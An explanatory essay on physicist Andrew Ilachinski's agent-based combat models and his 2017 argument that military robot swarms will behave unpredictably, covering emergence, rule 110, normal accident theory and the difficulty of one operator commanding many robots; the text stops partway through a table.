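# Andrew Ilachinski on military robot swarms and emergent behavior

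## From simulated combat to robot swarms: Ilachinski's background and method

Andrew Ilachinski is a physicist at CNA, a US non-profit that analyzes military operations. In the 1990s he built two of the earliest computer models to treat ground combat as the product of many individual soldiers following simple rules. In 2017 he applied the same approach to robot swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate without a central controller. He argues that nobody can, in general, work out what a swarm will do from the rules each robot follows, so swarms will sometimes surprise the people who design, test and command them.

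Ilachinski earned his doctorate at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, according to *Andrew Ilachinski*, an archived CNA staff biography, and his research has ranged from electronic warfare and terrorist networks to the effect of sonar on marine mammals. *EINSTein Goes to War*, a CNA primer (Fredlake and Wang, 2008), describes how a few Marine officers discovered the science of chaos and complexity in 1994 while looking well outside the usual military reading. One of them, Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, took over the Marine Corps's combat development command the next year and asked Ilachinski to find out whether complexity theory was useful for understanding land warfare. This led to a combat model called ISAAC and then a larger one called EINSTein.

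Two decades later, in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski (2017) set out to survey artificial intelligence and robotics for the US Department of Defense, identify what the department was overlooking, and recommend studies. The report is dated January 2017, and CNA released it that June. One of the four gaps he identified is that the military underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are, especially when they operate alongside one another.

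An October 2017 companion, Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, expands the executive summary but devotes much less space to swarms. Its case for unpredictability begins with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's programmers could not state the rules it used to choose its moves. AlphaGo is unpredictable because it is a single opaque machine, whereas a swarm can be unpredictable even when every rule its robots follow is known.

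### The vocabulary

Ilachinski uses "agent" to mean an individual part of a complex system, such as an ant, a simulated soldier or a robot, that senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses. A complex adaptive system consists of many agents that keep adjusting to one another and to their environment. They interact nonlinearly, meaning that a small change in one place can have a disproportionately large effect elsewhere. Robot swarms are one of his standard examples. He reserves "swarm" for large groups, suggesting more than about ten robots, and calls smaller ones multi-robot systems.

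Order in these systems is self-organized, meaning it arises from local interactions without outside direction. His example is foraging ants. An ant that finds food marks its trail with a chemical, other ants follow the trail and mark it again, and over time the colony settles on a short route without any ant comparing routes. When the food runs out, the chemical evaporates and the traffic stops.

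Ilachinski defines emergent behavior as a property of the whole that none of the parts has and that nobody can derive directly from them. He points out that a water molecule is not a vortex. He also offers a looser version, "emergence = novelty", under which complex systems almost always surprise their observers. The two definitions differ, since a flock of starlings still meets the stricter one after it has stopped surprising birdwatchers. A commander has reason to worry about surprise, but showing that a swarm flocks or forms a ring does not show that it will do anything unexpected. Ilachinski concedes that researchers still argue over what "emergence" and "complexity" mean.

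The report also uses "autonomous" in two senses. Ilachinski formally defines an autonomous system as one that composes and chooses its own courses of action from its understanding of the world and itself, including in situations nobody programmed it to handle. In the chapter on swarms, however, he calls individual robots autonomous because no central controller runs them. A robot can meet this less demanding standard with a few fixed rules, so his argument about swarms does not depend on advanced AI.

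### From flocking birds to simulated soldiers

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds programmed a flock of artificial birds, which he called Boids, with three rules:

1. Steer toward the middle of the neighboring Boids.
2. Never come too close to an obstacle or to another Boid.
3. Fly at the same speed and in the same direction as the neighbors.

Each Boid reacts only to its neighbors, and none of the rules describes a flock. Yet the Boids form a flock that turns together, splits around an obstacle and re-forms behind it. Ilachinski used these rules, with many refinements, as the core of ISAAC (Irreducible Semi-Autonomous Adaptive Combat) and EINSTein (Enhanced ISAAC Neural Simulation Tool). He also added behaviors such as pursuit, evasion, fighting and fleeing.

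He was reacting against a much older way of modeling battle. Ilachinski, in *EINSTein*, a book chapter on the model, begins with the equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1914. In their simplest form they are

dR/dt = −α_B·B and dB/dt = −α_R·R,

where R and B are the numbers of red and blue troops still fighting, and α_R and α_B are the rates at which one red or one blue unit inflicts losses. From these follows the "square law", α_R(R₀² − R²) = α_B(B₀² − B²), in which R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. If both sides shoot equally well and 100 red troops meet 60 blue, red destroys blue and has √(100² − 60²) = 80 troops left. The equations are easy to use, and many military models still contain them. But they take no account of where anyone is standing, or of the judgment and temperament of the people fighting. Attempts to fit them to historical battles have mostly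 been inconclusive, partly because the casualty records are so poor.

EINSTein simulates individual combatants on a grid. Each agent has a sight range, a firing range and a "personality", a set of numerical weights that determines how strongly it tends to approach or avoid friends, enemies and the two sides' flags. At every time step, the program works out who has been hit and finds the weights that apply to each agent's current situation. It then calculates a penalty for each possible move and sends the agent to the square with the lowest penalty, which may be its current one.

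In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent stands on a row of squares, with a friend three squares to its left, an enemy four squares to its right and the enemy's flag six squares to its right. The penalty for a square is the sum of its distances to the friend, enemy and flag, each multiplied by a weight, and the agent chooses the square with the lowest penalty. A healthy agent has weights of 1 for the friend, 5 for the enemy and 2 for the flag. An injured agent has weights of 5 for the friend, −5 for the enemy (the minus sign makes it prefer squares farther from the enemy) and 0 for the flag.

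| Move | Distance to friend | Distance to enemy | Distance to flag | Penalty if healthy | Penalty if injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square left | 2 | 5 | 7 | 41 | −15 |
| Stay | 3 | 4 | 6 | 35 | −5 |
| One square right | 4 | 3 | 5 | 29 | 5 |

The healthy agent advances and the injured one retreats toward its friend. The ratio of 5 to 1 is realistic for the model. Fredlake and Wang report that in many CNA studies, healthy agents were five times as inclined to advance toward enemies as toward friends, while injured agents had roughly the reverse inclination.

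Larger patterns appear when many agents make this calculation at once. One run in Ilachinski's *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL* (1997) has 200 fairly aggressive agents on each side. They jostle for position and march toward the enemy's corner, then lock together in a tight cluster at the center. At about step 80 the cluster bursts outward, and by step 140 the battle has split into small skirmishes across most of the field. The agents' weights concern only other agents and flags, and nothing in the program specifies the burst. Ilachinski was modest about such runs, and in *Exploring self organized emergence in an agent-based synthetic warfare lab* (2003) he still called EINSTein a "toy model".

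### Searching for rules that produce a wanted result

An analyst who wants agents that can do a particular job has to find the right weights. Ilachinski counted roughly 28 adjustable parameters for one ISAAC agent, leaving out communications and command. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁸ possible agents. He noted that many of the parameters depend on one another, but there are still far too many combinations to try them all.

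Ilachinski used a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies natural selection. The program starts with a population of "chromosomes", each a list of parameter values. It runs battles with each one and scores the results. It then creates the next generation by mixing the high scorers' values and altering some at random, and the cycle repeats. In ISAAC the score is a weighted sum of up to ten objectives, W = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₁₀m₁₀. The m's measure such things as time to the goal, friendly casualties, enemy casualties and hits on one's own side. The user sets the weights, the a's, so the soldiers that evolve depend on whether the user cares more about, for example, speed or survival.

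The algorithm breeds one side against an opponent whose personality and starting position stay fixed, so a winning personality may work only against that opponent. Fredlake and Wang add that the resulting combination of traits can be so complex that an analyst cannot say why it works, or it may depend on a variable with no clear counterpart in real soldiers.

That second complaint is much weaker when the agents are robots. A simulated Marine only roughly resembles a real one, but a rule that steers a simulated drone can be used directly in a real drone. Ilachinski writes that modeling is therefore moving from "simulations as distillations" of real systems to simulations that supply the rules themselves. Early agent-based models (he writes "multiagent-based") helped researchers understand how a flock or a battle takes shape, whereas swarm engineers start from the group behavior they want and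 look for rules that will generate it.

He sorts their methods into two classes. In behavior-based design, a person writes the rules, usually by trial and error. The designer runs the swarm, sees what is wrong, adjusts a rule and runs it again. Some designers give each robot a set of internal states and a probability of switching from one to another. Others treat the robots as particles that attract and repel each other. In a more formal variant, the designer first writes the desired group behavior as logical statements, then refines the individual rules until they are consistent with those statements.

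In automatic design, a computer searches for the robots' rules, using either the evolutionary search just described or reinforcement learning, in which robots try actions and receive rewards or penalties. Both methods take a lot of computing time because the space of possible behaviors is vast and the robots keep affecting one another. Reinforcement learning also has a credit-assignment problem. Suppose twenty robots search a building and find the target quickly. The group receives the reward, but the algorithm has to determine which robots' actions contributed, including those of a robot that helped by establishing that a room was empty. Evolutionary search can avoid this problem by scoring the whole group, but it is not guaranteed to converge on rules that work. Whichever method they use, designers cannot list in advance every situation the swarm will encounter, and the swarm changes its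 own surroundings as it acts.

Soon after the report came out, a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School applied automatic design to a drone swarm. In *The American Way of Swarm*, Air Force officers Schuety and Will (2018) built a wargame in which a decentralized swarm defends a base, and used a genetic algorithm to train the drones' local rules over repeated games. They used populations of 100 candidate rule sets, trained attackers and defenders in turn, and ran 780,000 games. Against a baseline attacker, the trained swarm reduced average damage to the base by 78 to 82 percent compared with the untrained swarm.

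This is good evidence that a search can find useful local rules for a defined mission without a central controller. The size of the gain is less informative because the comparison is with an untrained swarm. It doesn't show how the evolved rules would fare against rules handwritten by a competent engineer, or against central control, which Schuety and Will criticize for relying on perfect communications and overloading the operator. All the games took place in software, and the two officers list field tests as future work.

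The thesis is also consistent with the best-known sentence in Ilachinski's discussion of swarm design. He wrote that, as of November 2016, no general method existed that maps individual rules to a desired group behavior. Schuety and Will found rules for one game by playing it hundreds of thousands of times, which is what a designer does without such a method. But Ilachinski took the sentence from a survey published in 2013, and it describes the field in the middle of the last decade, not the design tools of late 2026. Faster computers and better learning algorithms speed up the search, and a designer who can search quickly may have little need for a general method. Even a fast search, though, requires running the swarm to learn what it does, and for some very simple systems of rules there is a proof that no shortcut exists.

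### How well the models have held up

If designers must rely on simulation, the simulations need to be right. CNA's first serious check of EINSTein used the history of the infantry squad. Taylor, Schmahl and Hashim (2000), in *Ground Combat Study*, collected the changes the US Army and Marine Corps had made to their squads since the early 1900s and looked for the causes, especially new weapons. If a technology had led an army to reorganize its squads, the model should show a similar effect when the analysts gave its agents that technology. The analysts said they were satisfied that EINSTein could "get the answer right" against the historical record.

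That is a weaker test than it sounds. The analysts moved back and forth between history and model until they had learned how to represent a given situation. This is a sensible way to learn a tool, but it makes agreement easier to reach than if they had fixed the settings before looking up the history. They were also checking their own organization's model, and they checked the direction of an effect rather than the number of casualties in a particular fight.

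Fredlake and Wang are more revealing because they report the failures. In one set of trials, equal forces fought with the defenders behind a low bank of earth, and the attackers rarely won. The analysts then added attackers and found that it took about three per defender to overrun the position routinely. That matches a familiar military rule of thumb, though its origin is unclear. In a harder case, 45 defenders on rocky ground faced 120 attackers with tanks and infantry vehicles, and lost 70 percent of the time. Looking at individual runs, the analysts noticed that the defense tended to hold when the few agents with heavy machine guns survived the opening of the battle. An average would have hidden this possible explanation, and Ilachinski says such models are most useful for suggesting explanations of this kind.

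A 2005 study tested seven kinds of small-unit action in EINSTein. Five worked, including patrols, ambushes and calling in an air strike. Infiltration failed, and so did fire and movement, in which one team pins the enemy down while another circles round to the flank. Both require soldiers to hold their fire, and EINSTein's agents shot at any enemy in range. The agents also didn't take cover under fire. They had no memory, so an agent chasing an enemy gave up as soon as the enemy turned a corner, and agents kept walking round a corner where a comrade had just died. Later versions of the program added memory and a "hunkered down" state.

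In the 2017 report, Ilachinski calls the validation of agent-based models across the field "less than satisfactory, at best". Developers each use their own procedure, and acceptance depends on luck in peer review. He describes one technique with some promise, "docking", in which researchers adjust two independently built models until they are fairly comparable, then check whether they give the same results. Docking can expose a programming mistake or a hidden assumption, but it cannot show that either model matches the world, because both may share the same error.

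Several of EINSTein's failures were failures to behave like people, which may not count against it as a model of robot swarms. A robot without memory really will abandon the chase at the corner, so a model that shows this is correct. EINSTein could still go wrong on physical problems such as drifting position fixes, slow reactions and unreliable radio, which it was never meant to represent.

In the CNA trials, blue losses went up when the analysts let blue squads communicate. Fredlake and Wang treat this as an artifact, because real Marines use radios to coordinate, while the agents used them only to find more enemies to run toward. But drones with the same rules would have no Marine's judgment to fall back on, so a better radio link could well increase their losses. A designer who had looked only at the individual rules might not expect this.

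## Why complexity theory predicts surprises from swarms

Ilachinski argues that knowing the rules followed by the parts of a complex adaptive system is usually not enough to work out what the whole will do, and that autonomous weapons are such systems. Because their parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one spreads to others before anyone can step in, he concludes that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period. The general claim about complex adaptive systems is much better supported than the conclusion about accidents.

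### Four properties of complex systems

Ilachinski lists nine properties that complex systems tend to share, and four of them are central to the argument. One is nonlinear interaction. His example is a neuron, which fires only when its accumulated charge passes a threshold. Robots' rules often contain thresholds too. Suppose a drone swerves whenever another comes within five meters. A light gust that narrows the gap from 5.1 meters to 4.9 can make it swerve, perhaps into the path of a third drone that then has to swerve as well. Ilachinski claims only that small disturbances may have large effects.

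The parts of a complex system also act on local information. No robot in a swarm sees the whole field, so the group can do badly even when each robot responds sensibly to what is nearby. If ten robots each detect the same gap in a perimeter and move to fill it, they may open several new ones.

Many of these systems have several metastable states, arrangements that survive a small push but give way to a larger one. A swarm ordered to circle a target might circle clockwise or counterclockwise, depending on where its robots started, until something knocks it into the other pattern. An engineer who always launches it from the same spot may never see the second pattern. For this reason, Ilachinski wants analysts to run their models from as many starting positions as they can.

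The remaining property is emergence. Ilachinski describes an experiment in which robots gathered scattered objects into clusters, although none of their individual actions had anything to do with clustering. He adds that different sets of local rules can produce much the same group behavior, so watching a swarm may not reveal which rules it follows.

In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) distinguish three kinds of emergence, some easier to follow than others. A clock has nominal emergence because its parts keep time together and the connection between them is clear. A flock of starlings has weak emergence because the flock plainly comes from the birds, but the mechanics are hard to trace. Strong emergence, for which their example is consciousness, would mean that nobody could reduce the whole to its parts.

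Robot swarms, like flocks of starlings, show weak emergence. Their behavior isn't mysterious, but people usually have to run a swarm to find out what it does. Vega and Nowzari don't think engineers should try to remove weak emergence altogether, because a swarm without it is probably too inflexible for unfamiliar conditions.

Ilachinski argues that even a single autonomous vehicle is a complex adaptive system. Its sensors feed software that estimates its position and interprets its surroundings. Other software plans a route, and an armed vehicle also has a targeting module that depends on both. The vehicle's movements change what its sensors pick up next, and its behavior also depends on the terrain, the mission and the operator. The description fits a swarm even better, because every vehicle is part of every other vehicle's surroundings.

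The comparison is reasonable but proves little by itself. Brains, economies and road traffic all have the same properties, yet they differ enormously in how often they surprise people. A modern car also contains many parts that interact nonlinearly, and it rarely surprises its driver. Ilachinski then uses a much simpler system to show how complex the behavior produced by simple rules can be.

### Rule 110

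A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. That gives eight possible situations, and a rule specifies what happens in each. Ilachinski's example is rule 110:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | Cell's next value |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
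| 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

Read from top to bottom, the right-hand column is 01101110, which is 110 in binary. Starting from a single 1 on a row of 0s, the rule produces:

```
Step 0:       1
Step 1:      11
Step 2:     111
Step 3:    1101
Step 4:   11111
Step 5:  110001
```

At step 3, a 0 appears because the middle cell of 111 had a 1 on each side. Ilachinski also shows a 600-cell run from a random start, in which particle-like structures travel across a repeating background.

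Mathematicians have proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Alan Turing's 1936 work established the halting theorem, which states that no program can always tell whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops forever". The predictor would then be wrong about that program. Since rule 110 can imitate any program, no general method can answer every question about its long-run future, such as whether a particular string of cells will ever appear.

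Ilachinski's example of such a question, whether a pattern will eventually die out, is a poor one for rule 110. A finite pattern on a row of 0s never dies out under that rule, because the cell just to the left of its leftmost 1 always becomes a 1. He also overstates the theorem by describing rule 110 as the most efficient simulation of itself. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting row, but not shortcuts in particular cases. For instance, rule 110's usual background pattern repeats exactly every seven steps, so anyone can predict how it will look after seven million steps without simulating them.

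Ilachinski adds in a footnote that the result strictly holds only for infinite rows, or for finite ones that can grow without limit. If 600 cells form a closed ring, they have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, roughly a 4 followed by 180 zeros. Each state determines the next, so the ring must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. A computer with enough time could therefore answer any question about the ring's future.

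Ilachinski later writes that people cannot "in principle" predict some behaviors of complex systems, except by exhaustively trying every possibility. That exception makes the behaviors predictable in principle, though trying every possibility would take more computation than any computer will ever manage. A drone swarm has finite memory and perhaps half an hour of battery life, and its commander mainly wants to know what it will do in that half hour.

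### From cellular automata to swarms

Rule 110 proves that a short list of rules can produce unpredictable behavior, but not that most short lists do. Some of the 256 rules of the same form are trivial. Under rule 254, a cell becomes a 1 unless it and both its neighbors are 0. A single 1 grows into 111, then 11111, and after t steps it is a solid block of 2t + 1 ones, so we can work out the result of a million steps without running the rule.

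Some rules for robots are predictable in the same way. Suppose three drones in a line, A, B and C, have to agree on an altitude. A and C can each communicate only with B. In every round, each drone replaces its altitude with the average of its own and those of the drones it can hear.

| Round | Drone A (m) | Drone B (m) | Drone C (m) | Gap between highest and lowest (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 190 | 90 |
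| 1 | 115 | 140 | 160 | 45 |
| 2 | 127.5 | 138.3 | 150 | 22.5 |

The gap halves every time. The final altitude can also be calculated in advance. It is (2 × 100 + 3 × 130 + 2 × 190) / 7, or about 138.6 meters, where each drone's starting altitude is weighted by the number of altitudes that drone averages. Mathematicians have proved that families of such consensus rules, including some for flocking, converge as long as the robots stay connected often enough.

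These proofs answer the strongest version of Ilachinski's claim. He doubts that any set of equations will predict the full range of swarm behavior, and he is probably right, but an engineer only needs to predict one swarm and can choose its rules to make that easier. The guarantees are narrow, however. If jamming cuts the link between B and C, C stays at its own altitude while A and B settle on another. A proof of convergence also doesn't rule out collisions on the way. It removes one source of surprise, but only if its assumptions hold in the field.

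Ilachinski also distinguishes explanation from prediction. Evolutionary theory explains why there are so many species without predicting which ones will appear. Likewise, he writes, researchers learned much of what they know about the statistics of traffic jams from models of individual vehicles. He therefore advises analysts to spend less effort on forecasting specific outcomes and more on finding what causes classes of behavior, how widely behavior can fluctuate and how often extreme events occur.

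Those extremes may be more common than in a bell curve. According to the theory of self-organized criticality, some systems drift on their own into a state where a tiny disturbance can set off a chain reaction of any size. Ilachinski says researchers have found this pattern in combat, but admits that its relevance to robot swarms is unclear.

An estimate of how often something happens is still a prediction, and often the one a commander needs. If a swarm splits in two in 3 of every 100 runs, a commander can plan for that without knowing which runs. In the *Responsible AI Symposium* of the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, Trusilo points out that a swarm can become more reliable even as its individual drones become less predictable. For example, a swarm can still complete a search if one drone wanders off course and another covers its area, even though nobody could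 have forecast either flight path.

### Normal accidents

Ilachinski uses normal accident theory to argue that some surprises will be harmful. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out this theory in his book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow holds that in certain technologies, small and apparently unrelated failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster. One of his cases is the crash of a DC-10 airliner at Chicago in 1979. An engine and its mounting tore away from the left wing, which caused the slats on the front edge of that wing to retract and disabled two warnings, one for slats out of position and one for a stall. According to the official investigation, a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these three problems, but not with all of them at that point in the flight.

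Perrow classifies systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions range from linear, where failures follow familiar paths, to complex, where failures combine in ways nobody planned. Coupling ranges from loose to tight, and the tighter it is, the less time and room there is to work around a failure.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Post office: staff can isolate a fault and carry on | Dam: engineers can foresee most failures but have little room to improvise |
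| **Complex interactions** | University: surprises are common, but there is time to adjust | Nuclear plant: a surprise can spread before anyone understands it |

Ilachinski says that autonomous weapons "inarguably" belong in the same category as nuclear plants. He expects failures to come from interactions inside the system, human control with unforeseen effects, and surroundings the designers did not anticipate.

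Ilachinski's case for placing swarms at the complex end of the first axis depends on changing what "complex" means. Perrow calls interactions complex when operators cannot easily see or understand them. Ilachinski explains the axis mathematically, by whether effects are proportional to their causes. A light switch is nonlinear in this sense, since pressing it halfway does nothing and pressing a little harder turns on the light, but it is easy to understand. Showing that robots interact nonlinearly therefore doesn't show that their interactions are complex in Perrow's sense. Swarms may well have many hidden interactions too, but that must be established for each design.

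The word "inevitable" also needs care, because almost any machine will have an accident eventually, including machines with no emergent behavior. Ilachinski mentions eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down in 2007 as they crossed the international date line. If a system has a one in a thousand chance of an accident on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 5,000 missions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the chance per mission is one in a million, it is about half a percent. The important question is whether engineers can make accidents rare enough. Perrow's distinctive claim is that safeguards may not achieve this, because each one adds more parts and interactions.

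Coupling is the weaker part of Ilachinski's case. He lists fault tolerance among the advantages of swarms, meaning that when one robot fails, the others can often finish the job, which is close to a definition of loose coupling. A swarm that loses five of its hundred drones and spreads out the rest to cover the gaps has far more slack than an airliner that loses an engine.

A swarm can be loosely coupled in one respect and tightly coupled in another, as with the three drones. If C crashes and stops transmitting, A and B average their starting altitudes and settle safely at 115 meters. If C instead has a broken altimeter and keeps reporting 20 meters whatever it hears from B, A and B descend toward 20 meters, and both are within about three meters of it after 20 rounds. If the drones exchange readings ten times a second, this takes two seconds, too little time for an operator to notice and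 react. Imani and Lan argue more generally in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that safe group behavior depends on the integrity of local information and of the links the machines use to coordinate.

Swarms can therefore absorb the loss of a robot and still spread a bad reading very quickly. But engineers can choose how tightly the drones are linked. They could give each drone a minimum altitude, or have it ignore any neighbor whose readings are far from its own. A drone that ignores odd readings may ignore a true one. Still, these options make it hard to place every autonomous weapon in the same corner of Perrow's chart.

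Researchers who study high-reliability organizations have a different reply to Perrow. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric utilities, which ran hazardous, tightly coupled technology with few serious accidents. They credited backups, constant training and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings if the deck looks unsafe. Perrow's side answers that a good record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan documented a long series of near misses with US nuclear weapons behind an apparently excellent safety record.

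A sailor on a carrier has time to look at the deck and wave off an aircraft, but nobody has time to correct a false altitude that spreads through a swarm in two seconds, so the safeguard must already be in the software. Carrier crews also practice every day with equipment that changes slowly, while a single update can change the behavior of every robot in a swarm overnight. The research on carriers gives good reason to doubt that accidents must be frequent, but its methods work best where people have time to use them.

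### Critics of emergence in military swarming

Direct scholarly criticism of Ilachinski's report is hard to find. Academic critics of military swarming usually accept that swarms are unpredictable and ask what follows. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that armed forces learned from complexity science to see ant colonies, markets and machines as networks that process information, which made it natural to copy the rules of one into another. But he argues that an army that copies a natural swarm inherits its dangers along with its benefits, because both come from the same nonlinear interactions.

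Army ants normally keep a column together by following the ant in front, but ants that lose the main trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. Robot swarms won't necessarily have this problem, because an engineer could, for example, make each robot leave any trail after ten minutes. But Hälterlein argues that interfering with a swarm can weaken its ability to organize itself, or even cause the behavior that commanders wanted to prevent.

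Hälterlein sees military thinking about command and control changing as a result. Commanders set goals and limits and leave the details to the swarm, rather than directing each machine. They try to keep the swarm at the "edge of chaos", orderly enough to hold together and loose enough to adapt. Control is then spread across people and machines, and Hälterlein thinks participants in legal debates go wrong when they look for it in only one or the other. This is thin practical advice because he gives no way to measure how close a real swarm is to the edge. Ilachinski, who includes the edge of chaos among his nine properties, concedes that the idea is loosely defined.

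Hälterlein adds little independent evidence on predictability. He cites Ilachinski four times, always in support, including for the link between nonlinearity and failure. He also quotes the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who in 2000 doubted that a military swarm should lack central strategic control and wanted someone to keep an overview of the battle. A swarm that receives orders from such a person no longer relies on local information alone, so the theory may apply less strongly to real forces.

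In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, Crogan doubts that this kind of supervision would work. He mainly criticizes *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report in which the defense analyst Paul Scharre urged the United States to develop robot swarms. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Crogan argues that people think reflectively only some of the time and otherwise act from habit. He says that handing combat to machines that simply perceive and react would lead to "emergent stupidity", in which soldiers would have fewer occasions to reflect and lose the experience they need to judge who is a combatant and what response is appropriate.

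Crogan accepts the claim that swarms are unpredictable from the people promoting them and does not test it. His best objection, a more practical one, is to Scharre's reliance on human supervisors to restrain a swarm that misbehaves. Scharre himself warns of "flash wars" that machines could start faster than policymakers can make decisions, and Crogan asks how the supervisors would know what was happening in time to stop it. Philosophy cannot settle that question, but researchers can test whether people watching a swarm can predict what it will do next.

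## Experiments with laboratory swarms and human operators

The physical evidence in Ilachinski's report comes mainly from four experiments in which real robots followed a few local rules and did something useful as a group. The experiments show that such rules work outside simulations, but none included an opponent. Ilachinski also looked for ways for one person to command a large group of robots, and in 2016 he found none that anyone had validated. In later trials, one person was in charge of about 100 robots, although a central program did some of the coordinating.

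### Robots that sort, build and fly

In a 1994 experiment by Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, robots gathered scattered objects into clusters, an idea taken from ants sorting their brood. As Ilachinski describes it, the robots wandered at random around a fenced area. They could not communicate, and each detected only what was directly in front of it. Whether a robot picked up or put down an object depended on how many of the same kind it had come across. If a robot carrying a red object is more likely to drop it after meeting several other red ones, any small pile of red objects that forms by chance will tend to grow, and a bigger pile attracts still more.

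Ilachinski concedes that a central planner could sort the objects more efficiently. But the planner would have to know where every object was, and its robots would need maps and some way to cope when an object wasn't where they expected, none of which the wandering robots need.

Harvard's TERMES robots, introduced in 2014, build towers, castles and pyramids from foam bricks. Each robot can climb a step one brick high, pick up a brick and set it down in front of itself. It detects nearby bricks and robots, and tracks its position relative to the first brick. The robots coordinate through stigmergy, responding to changes others have made to the surroundings rather than to messages. For example, a robot can use a brick placed by another as a step. If one robot breaks down, the others continue building.

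Ilachinski says, correctly, that the same rules would work for 5 robots or 500, but 500 robots might spend much of their time blocking one another. He lists interference among the drawbacks of using many robots. In a related Harvard experiment that year, a thousand tiny robots assembled themselves into complex shapes. The researchers had programmed the shapes in advance, so the experiment is better evidence that swarms can do what their designers intend than that they behave unexpectedly.

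The experiment closest to a military swarm came from Eötvös University in Hungary, also in 2014. Its multi-rotor drones flew outdoors as a flock, following rules much like Reynolds's for Boids. They could form rotating rings and straight lines, and queue to pass through a gap in a wall. Ilachinski writes that earlier attempts had always involved some constraint, such as flying indoors or relying on a central computer.

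The Hungarian engineers had to handle physical problems that EINSTein leaves out, such as drifting GPS positions and slow reactions. A simulated Boid has its neighbors' exact positions and reacts at once. If two real drones fly toward each other at 5 meters per second each and take half a second to react, the gap between them shrinks by 5 meters before either begins to turn.

A flock that copes with these problems may still do badly in combat. An enemy could jam the GPS signals that the Hungarian drones relied on, or knock down a TERMES staircase while the robots were building it. The researchers also chose the tasks and the surroundings, so the robots were less likely to meet a situation nobody had planned for.

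### How a commander's work grows with the swarm

Ilachinski traces research on one person controlling several robots to doctoral theses of the 1990s. He describes the difficulty of the job in terms of cognitive complexity, a concept the researcher Michael Lewis introduced in 2013 for how the operator's mental effort grows with the number of robots, n. Lewis distinguishes three classes of complexity and writes them in the notation computer scientists use for a program's running time.

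| Situation | Operator's effort | With 60 robots | With 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots coordinate among themselves | Constant, O(1) | 1 order | 1 order |
| Each robot needs its own instructions | Proportional to n, O(n) | 60 tasks | 120 tasks |
| What one robot should do depends on the others | Faster than proportional, O(>n) | Up to 1,770 pairs | Up to 7,140 pairs |

One order is enough if, for example, the operator marks an area and the robots divide up the search themselves. If each robot searches a separate building and needs its own instructions, the operator's work grows in proportion to the number of robots. At ten seconds per robot, an operator needs ten minutes to instruct all 60. A second operator would halve that time because the tasks are independent.

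Adding operators helps less when the robots depend on one another. Sixty robots form 1,770 pairs. If two operators take 30 robots each, 900 of those pairs are split between them, so the operators must keep consulting each other. In a study Ilachinski cites, robots had to work together to push boxes, and their operators quickly became so busy that they had little time for anything else.

The figure of 1,770 applies only if every robot's task depends on every other's. If 60 robots travel in single file and each has to avoid only the one in front, just 59 pairs matter. Constant effort does not grow with the swarm, but it can still be large. Finding one order that makes 60 robots do the right thing may be harder than steering a single robot.

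### Four ways to give orders

Ilachinski lists four methods of control, all of which aim to keep the operator's effort constant by treating the swarm as a single unit.

In behavior-based control, the operator picks from simple built-in behaviors, such as loitering or rallying at a point. The operator can also steer one robot that the others follow, or one that they avoid, which makes it easier to split the group. Like the designer, the operator doesn't know how a change to individual robots will affect the whole swarm, so Ilachinski thinks the method works best for simple missions that need few rules.

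In policy-based control, the operator sets only goals and limits, such as "search the valley and stay south of the river", and the robots choose how to comply. These orders must be precise enough for a machine to follow, yet simple enough for an operator who cannot program to give. Language models have made it much easier to turn spoken or written orders into commands that software can use. But a correct translation does not determine how the swarm will carry out the order. The drones could stay south of the river and still bunch up along the bank, leaving the rest of the valley unsearched.

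Playbook control is modeled on American football. The operator calls a play, and each robot has its part stored in advance. Ilachinski says this should in principle require less communication than some other methods. It works less well in situations that no existing play covers.

A proxy agent is software that stands between the operator and the robots and negotiates on the swarm's behalf. Ilachinski gives no drawback, but the operator sees the swarm only through the proxy and may have no other way to discover that the proxy's information is wrong or out of date.

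### When to leave a swarm alone

In a 2014 study that Ilachinski cites, Nagavalli, Luo and Sycara showed that badly timed commands can break a swarm apart. Suppose a flock's drones have a radio range of 50 meters, and its front and rear halves drift 45 meters apart during a turn. The halves close up again if the operator does nothing. But if the operator orders another turn and the front half responds first, the gap may grow beyond 50 meters, splitting the flock into two groups that are out of contact with each other.

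A swarm can perform better if the operator lets it settle before giving the next command, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". This makes supervision harder, because a swarm that looks disorganized may be about to recover without help.

Communication delay makes the timing even harder. In a 2012 study of a foraging swarm, Walker and colleagues found that longer delays worsened performance, but Ilachinski reports that the harm could be reduced if the operator could predict the swarm's behavior. The operator therefore needs a fair idea of where the swarm will be when an order arrives.

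### Who coordinates the swarm

How much an operator can predict also depends on how the robots coordinate. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sets out four models, from the most centralized to the least:

| Model | How it works | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
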